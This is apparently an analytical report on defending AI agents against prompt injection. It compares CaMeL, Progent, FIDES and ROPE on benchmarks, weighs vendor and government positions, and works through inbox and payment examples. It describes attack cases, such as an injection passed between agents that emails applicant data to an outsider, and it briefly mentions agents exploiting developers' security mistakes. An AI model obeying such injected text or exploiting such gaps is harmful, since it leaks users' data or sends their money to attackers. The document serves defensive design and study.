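| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

On every model, AutoDojo's adaptive attack raised the success rate against Progent by at most about two percentage points over the static attack, far less than it did against the filter PIGuard. CaMeL's few failures all occurred in travel tasks. They may not be hijackings in the usual sense, because Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when it only changes the agent's text.

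CaMeL will probably hold up, because rewording an injection helps when a model reads it and decides what to do next, and CaMeL's planning model never reads it. Progent depends more on a model's judgment. These figures may understate its risk because Ma and colleagues, to save money, ran AutoDojo's practice attacks against a cheaper policy model than the one in the final test.

Both tests involved far less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking filters, and Ma and colleagues point out that Nasr's team tested no system of this kind. An attacker with more resources would probably look for goals achievable through permitted actions, and Narisetty and colleagues name such attacks as the next thing to test.

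### What the rules leave exposed

An attacker can do damage without causing a forbidden tool call. Under CaMeL, the stranger's message can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, so CaMeL would not prevent the missing contract deadline in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an attacker gets a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among options that are all valid. CaMeL's developers explicitly say that it isn't meant to stop attacks that only change text.

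These systems can also fail when labels or policies are wrong. Each one trusts the user's message, so a stranger's email pasted into the chat becomes part of a trusted request. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Progent's policy model can also misjudge what a task needs. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks got through, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

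The enforcing software can have gaps too. Progent can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, but it then doesn't cover tools built into the agent. CaMeL's developers showed that information can leak indirectly, for example through an error that the attacker provokes. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), secrets can also leak through how long a step takes, even when the software controls the data perfectly. These leaks are slower and harder to exploit than an attack that makes the agent forward an inbox. A flaw like the forged click in Claude for Chrome is more serious, because the attacker's action looks like the user's own request, which is the one input these systems trust.

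Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an injection can get past CaMeL when one agent passes text to another. They built a team in which one agent coordinated two others, and protected each with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injection. The coordinating agent never read the injection, but it pasted the summary containing it into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its planner read the injection as trusted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

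They had switched the policies off to test the plans alone. A policy based on origin probably wouldn't have helped, because the outsider's address arrived inside a trusted request. The fix was to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keep the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% rate shows how easily a standard benchmark can miss a gap an attacker could target.

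### Tasks that take direction from outside text

Fixed rules work worst when the user asks the assistant to do whatever the messages require. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads the messages, so the program can't include steps that are given only in the messages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* concludes that designs of this type have no solution for tasks whose steps come from untrusted data.

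In many tasks, the agent has to see the data before it can choose its actions. When Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, they found this was true of 5% of the office tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES often failed on these because its policy, as designed, blocked the agent from making a payment once it had opened the file.

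Wang and colleagues reviewed 78 papers on prompt injection and found that existing defenses generally neglect these tasks. Current systems deal with them in three ways, each with a drawback.

- FIDES can offer a menu. A quarantined model reads the email and picks one of a few permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the message. A stranger can still choose from the menu, and the agent can do nothing that its designer left off.
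- Progent can ask for more permissions as it goes. Someone then has to tell Alice's to-do list from a stranger's, and people approve such requests too readily. Without approval, the agent often has only reading tools, which keep it safe but unable to finish.
- *ARGUS* (2026) argues that a defense should check whether the whole chain of reasons behind an action is benign. That would permit more legitimate work, but it needs judgment about meaning, so an attacker again has something to mislead.

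Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area. No rule based on where a request comes from can solve it completely, because a colleague's legitimate request and a stranger's malicious one both come from the inbox. A list of trusted senders would help, but not if the stranger had taken over the colleague's account.

### The price in usefulness and effort

In its developers' tests, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77%, a loss that looks acceptable for most purposes. Ma and colleagues found a far larger loss, between 25 and 51 percentage points, but their models were mostly small or old, whereas CaMeL's developers used o3, a strong reasoning model at the time. Ma and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which suit CaMeL best because few of them depend on instructions in what the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the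 loss from their extended version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest ones. Current leading models may therefore lose much less than Ma and colleagues' figures suggest.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, is a harder test because its 60 tasks in coding, shopping and daily life are more open-ended. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which left the agents with little practical use. In AgentDyn's tests, agents using CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any model.

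A narrower rule may keep more of the agent's usefulness. ROPE, a 2026 system, checks the source of only a call's sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. On AgentDyn, the agent with ROPE completed 43.3% of the tasks when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, and AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 25.0% and 0.7%. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so independent tests would be valuable.

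These systems also need more computation. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and in Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Writing policies may limit adoption more than the extra computation does. CaMeL needs its own policies for each set of tools, which is why Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn. FIDES needs someone to label every data source. Progent's policy model saves most of this work, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes both of Progent's options as weak, because people make mistakes when they write the rules by hand and the model that updates the rules relies on careful prompting. It recommends that a separate, isolated model judge the updates.

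CaMeL checks one call at a time, so even a correct policy can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of possible steps and checks every path against rules, for example that no payment uses a recipient or an amount from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can repair the program. The check is conservative about loops by design, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

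Progent lets a company set a few permanent rules that no later rule can override and leave the rest of the policy to the policy model. An inbox assistant might need only two, one against sending mail to addresses outside an approved list and one against deleting anything. These rules would block the stranger's forwarding request even if the assistant, the policy model and the user all failed to catch it. The first rule would also block some legitimate messages to new contacts, which the user would then have to send by hand.

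## How much to rely on the model and how much on the system

Fixed limits make agents less useful and take effort, so designers want to know how much protection they can leave to the model instead. Some Anthropic employees regard prompt injection as close to solved in their own products. OpenAI and several governments' security agencies expect some attacks to keep working and advise designers to plan for that.

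### The case that it is nearly solved

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026). According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he added that the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when Anthropic combines a well-aligned model with probes and auto mode. The Decoder reported that without auto mode, browser attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5.

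The claims grew stronger in August, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, wrote that Anthropic should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Cat Wu, a colleague, had already said that the team had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risk was far lower than with an average human reviewer.

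Anthropic had good results, including the commissioned test in which all 720 attacks on its newest models in auto mode failed. Stronger attackers have done better since. In the September coding test, the newer Shade succeeded in nearly a fifth of its attempts on Opus 5 with probes on. That doesn't directly contradict Cherny, because the test used probes without the rest of auto mode. Rehberger's August attack was run against auto mode, and Crosley reports that each version of it worked in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they do show that "~0" does not hold for every attacker.

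Wu's comparison with human reviewers has better support, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. This supports replacing approval requests with auto mode, but it doesn't show that an agent in auto mode can safely have more access. Willison accepts the comparison but still wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026 on the scale of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, responded to Anthropic's announcement by putting more effort into running agents without access to harmful tools or data.

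Even if Cherny is right, the claim covers only one developer's models in that developer's own software. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, points out that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other developer, had an attack success rate of 16.5% at 15 attempts. ClawSouls adds that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were both above 60% on the same benchmark, and concludes that a company using several models can't treat one model's resistance as its security plan. That conclusion is sound, although ClawSouls promotes a product for such companies.

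Attackers can also reuse attacks developed for one model against another. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's AI standards center, reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest were especially likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. A company that uses a strong model for difficult work and a cheaper one for sorting mail should therefore expect attacks that work on the first to work on the second.

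### The case that it may never be

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* described this as a setback for the whole vision of AI agents. OpenAI was more hopeful, and expects that finding attacks early and quickly training against them will keep making attacks harder and more expensive. It concedes, though, that the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

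In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. A filter that screens incoming text then has to detect lies, often without the context it needs. OpenAI therefore wants designers to limit what a successful attack can do.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and a few will succeed. The company trains its staff, but its software also caps the refund that any customer can get. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human would have in the same job and giving the agent those controls.

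The comparison with people is useful because nobody demands employees who can't be fooled. But it doesn't account for scale, because a con artist has to deceive each employee separately, whereas a message that hijacks one copy of an assistant will probably hijack many others. On the other hand, a developer who discovers the trick can retrain the model behind every copy, which no company can do with its staff.

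In the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that because language models don't separate instructions from data, developers have no counterpart to the parameterized query, and that it is "very possible" they will never find one. Schneier goes further and treats it as known that prompt injection can't be prevented in the general case, but he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

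This argument explains why no developer can promise a rate of exactly zero. It doesn't show that the rate must be high, and a new kind of model might one day separate the two. Cherny and OpenAI also disagree less than their words suggest, because Cherny was describing attacks people had tried, while OpenAI was describing every attack anyone might try. In practice, the two camps disagree about how much power to give an agent that has passed every test so far. Anthropic is cautious about this too, and still tells people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

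David C also warns that agents could repeat the history of SQL injection if companies build them into everything before thinking about prompt injection. Attackers had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when much of the web relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of breaches followed before safer defaults made it rare. We can't yet judge this forecast by the small number of confirmed victims, because SQL attacks also peaked late.

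### What official guidance asks for

David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model can use every tool the model can call, and to ask whether that would be acceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. For designers who go ahead, David C recommends reducing the model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal them.

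Security agencies from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the US are stricter still. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the inbox assistant, because almost any inbox contains sensitive mail. That is sensible for a power station or a defense ministry, but ordinary offices would have to give up much of what they want agents for, and many will probably ignore the advice.

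In early 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed both system measures, such as least privilege, and model measures, such as training models to rank instructions. Respondents tended to favor system measures. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most frequent requests included a layer of fixed rules to enforce policy, narrowly scoped credentials, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and human oversight that increases with the risk.

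CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to give agents only the access their tasks require, restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. It also advises them to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security.

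These practices address agents that break their operators' rules without anyone telling them to. Prompt injection is a separate case because, according to a footnote, an agent obeying an injection counts as instructed. But the recommended limits also contain a hijacked agent. A rule against unapproved network addresses works whether the agent tries to reach one because of a malicious email, a misunderstanding or an overeager attempt to finish its task. A company therefore gets some value from such limits even if injection becomes very rare.

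OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, reached a similar position. When it announced new guidance in September, OWASP (2026) quoted Steve Wilson, who founded its list for language models. Wilson wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put "enforceable controls" around what it can access and do. OWASP also took over a new Agent Control Standard, meant to help companies enforce rules while agents run. In its separate list for agents, OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

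OWASP's 2026 list for language models again ranks prompt injection first, but the evidence for that ranking is mixed. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells red-teaming software, OWASP based three quarters of the ranking on a vote of practitioners and one quarter on 6,639 classified incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's project leaders think companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks become public. They may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed.

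The vote and the incidents did agree about "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third. The term covers agents with more tools, permissions or independence than their work requires, such as an agent that only needs to read email but can also send it. OWASP's incident record is therefore better evidence for limiting what agents can do than for any particular estimate of how often attackers hijack them.

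### Why a lower rate can mean more harm

A falling attack success rate reduces total harm only if exposures, meaning cases where an agent reads a text that contains an attack, don't grow faster than the rate falls. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured.

| | Exposures per day | Success rate | Successful attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
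| Later model | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Each attack is a tenth as likely to hijack the later model, but the model's agents face a hundred times as many attacks, so ten times as many succeed.

Whether an individual user is worse off depends on where the new exposures come from. If the product has a hundred times as many users, each faces a tenth of the old risk. If the same users have their agents read a hundred times as much, each faces ten times the old risk. In both cases, a bank or a government that has to deal with all the victims has ten times as many.

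The number of attacks also changes with the success rate. Some attackers will give up when their messages almost never work, and others will start as agents gain access to more valuable accounts. Nobody has published attack counts that would show which effect is larger.

Harm depends on one more quantity, the average loss from each successful attack:

*H* = *N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of exposures, *p* the success rate and *L* the average loss. Training a model to resist injections lowers *p*. A cap on payments lowers *L*, and removing a tool can lower both. The danger in a very good test score is that people respond to it by giving the agent more access, which raises *L* and probably *N* as well. In the example, a user who trusted the later model with a bank account that the earlier one could not touch might easily lose more than the tenfold improvement in *p* had saved.

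### What only the model can judge

The model's own resistance still matters. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attacks that try to get ChatGPT to leak a conversation fail because the model has been trained to refuse. Another defense, Safe Url, handles the rest by checking whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If it is, Safe Url either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it and tells the agent to find another way.

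A resistant model keeps approval requests rare enough that a user might still pay attention to one. If the model fell for many more attacks, users would see many more of these requests and would soon stop reading them.

Training a model to resist hijacking also protects people who never set up any limits. Someone has to write and maintain the rules for a system like CaMeL, and many small companies and private users won't.

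The main limitation of a fixed rule is that it can't judge meaning. It can check a recipient, an amount or the origin of a piece of text, but it can't tell whether a colleague's request makes sense or a summary is misleading. If the attacker wants something the agent is allowed to do, only the model or an attentive person can prevent the harm. A designer can tighten the rules so that the agent is allowed to do less, but this makes it less useful. OpenAI advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of websites where possible, and to avoid telling it to review their email and do whatever is needed. This is good advice, but following it removes some of the main reasons for having an agent.

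A sufficiently good model could change this balance. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human worker, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. A company could then reasonably trust an agent with the powers it gives its employees. But companies limit even employees with excellent records, for example by capping the refunds a clerk can issue.

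### Three agents compared

How much you have to rely on the model depends on the agent's job. The table compares three agents, assuming the software that enforces each limit works.

| Agent | What model resistance contributes | What a fixed limit contributes | Harm that remains if the model is fully hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only public web pages | Keeps answers accurate | Leaves almost nothing to steal or change | False or slanted answers |
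| Drafts email for approval | Keeps lies and private details out of drafts | Stops any mail from leaving without the user | Harmful drafts the user approves; hidden messages |
| Sends money | Questions suspicious bills and requests | Restricts who can be paid and how much | Losses up to the cap; wrong payments to approved payees |

Suppose an agent reads public web pages and has no logins, private files or memory between sessions. Its software lets it open only addresses that came from a search engine, not ones it composed itself. These limits remove almost all risk of theft or destruction, no matter how easily the model is fooled.

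They do not improve the quality of the answer. Microsoft sums up OWASP's list for agents by saying that agents' failures are rarely "bad output" but bad outcomes. For this agent, bad output is the only harm left, and only the model's resistance reduces it. A page might persuade the agent to recommend a particular brand of running shoes, which would do little harm, or a fraudulent investment, which could do a great deal. The harm also grows if another program acts on the answer without a person checking it. For ordinary research with a human reader, a designer can rely on the model, because a wrong answer usually does little harm and the reader can look at the sources.

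**Drafting email.** This agent reads the user's inbox and writes replies, but it has no sending tool. The stranger's request to forward private mail now fails unless the user sends the email. The user's approval is also more reliable here than in most cases, because an email in the user's own name is easier to judge than a technical command, and Claude Code users do reject many of the plans they are asked to read.

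A hijacked model could still write a polite reply to the stranger that includes a detail from someone else's message. A busy user might approve it because the recipient would look right, as the person whose email they were answering. David C's rule about privileges would prevent this by giving the agent no access to other mail while it handled the stranger's message, but the agent could then no longer answer a new customer's question by looking up what a colleague had written.

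The hijacked model could also leave an urgent message out of its summary, as in the contest scenario with the contract deadline. No approval step catches this, because the user never sees the message. The software could reduce the harm by listing every new message beside the summary, at least for users who read the list. For everything else, this agent depends on both a resistant model and an attentive user. That is acceptable for routine correspondence, but not for an inbox where one leaked detail could ruin a negotiation.

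For sending money, the fixed limits matter most. The software can restrict payments to approved payees, cap each payment and the daily total, and require the user to confirm any new payee in the bank's own app, where the agent can't write the text the user sees. In the illustrative figures, if each of the 1,000 successful attacks took $5,000, the daily loss would be $5 million. With a $50 cap, it would be at most $50,000. To get the same reduction from the model alone, the developer would have to make it another hundred times harder to hijack and be sure that no better attacker was about to appear.

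The model's judgment still matters within the limits the system sets. An approved supplier, or a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox, can send an inflated bill that satisfies every rule if the amount is below the cap. A good model might notice that the bill is twice the usual amount or covers work that nobody ordered. A policy strict enough to stop such payments tends to stop legitimate ones too, as FIDES's did in AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company that wants the agent to pay bills unattended therefore has to accept some risk that only the model's judgment reduces.

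It can choose the size of that risk by setting the cap. A household might let an agent spend $50 a day and accept an occasional loss for the convenience. A company that pays suppliers six-figure sums can't set a useful cap that low, so it should have the agent prepare those payments and a person check each one against the original order. If the company pays too many bills for anyone to check properly, David C's advice applies, and a language model shouldn't send the money.
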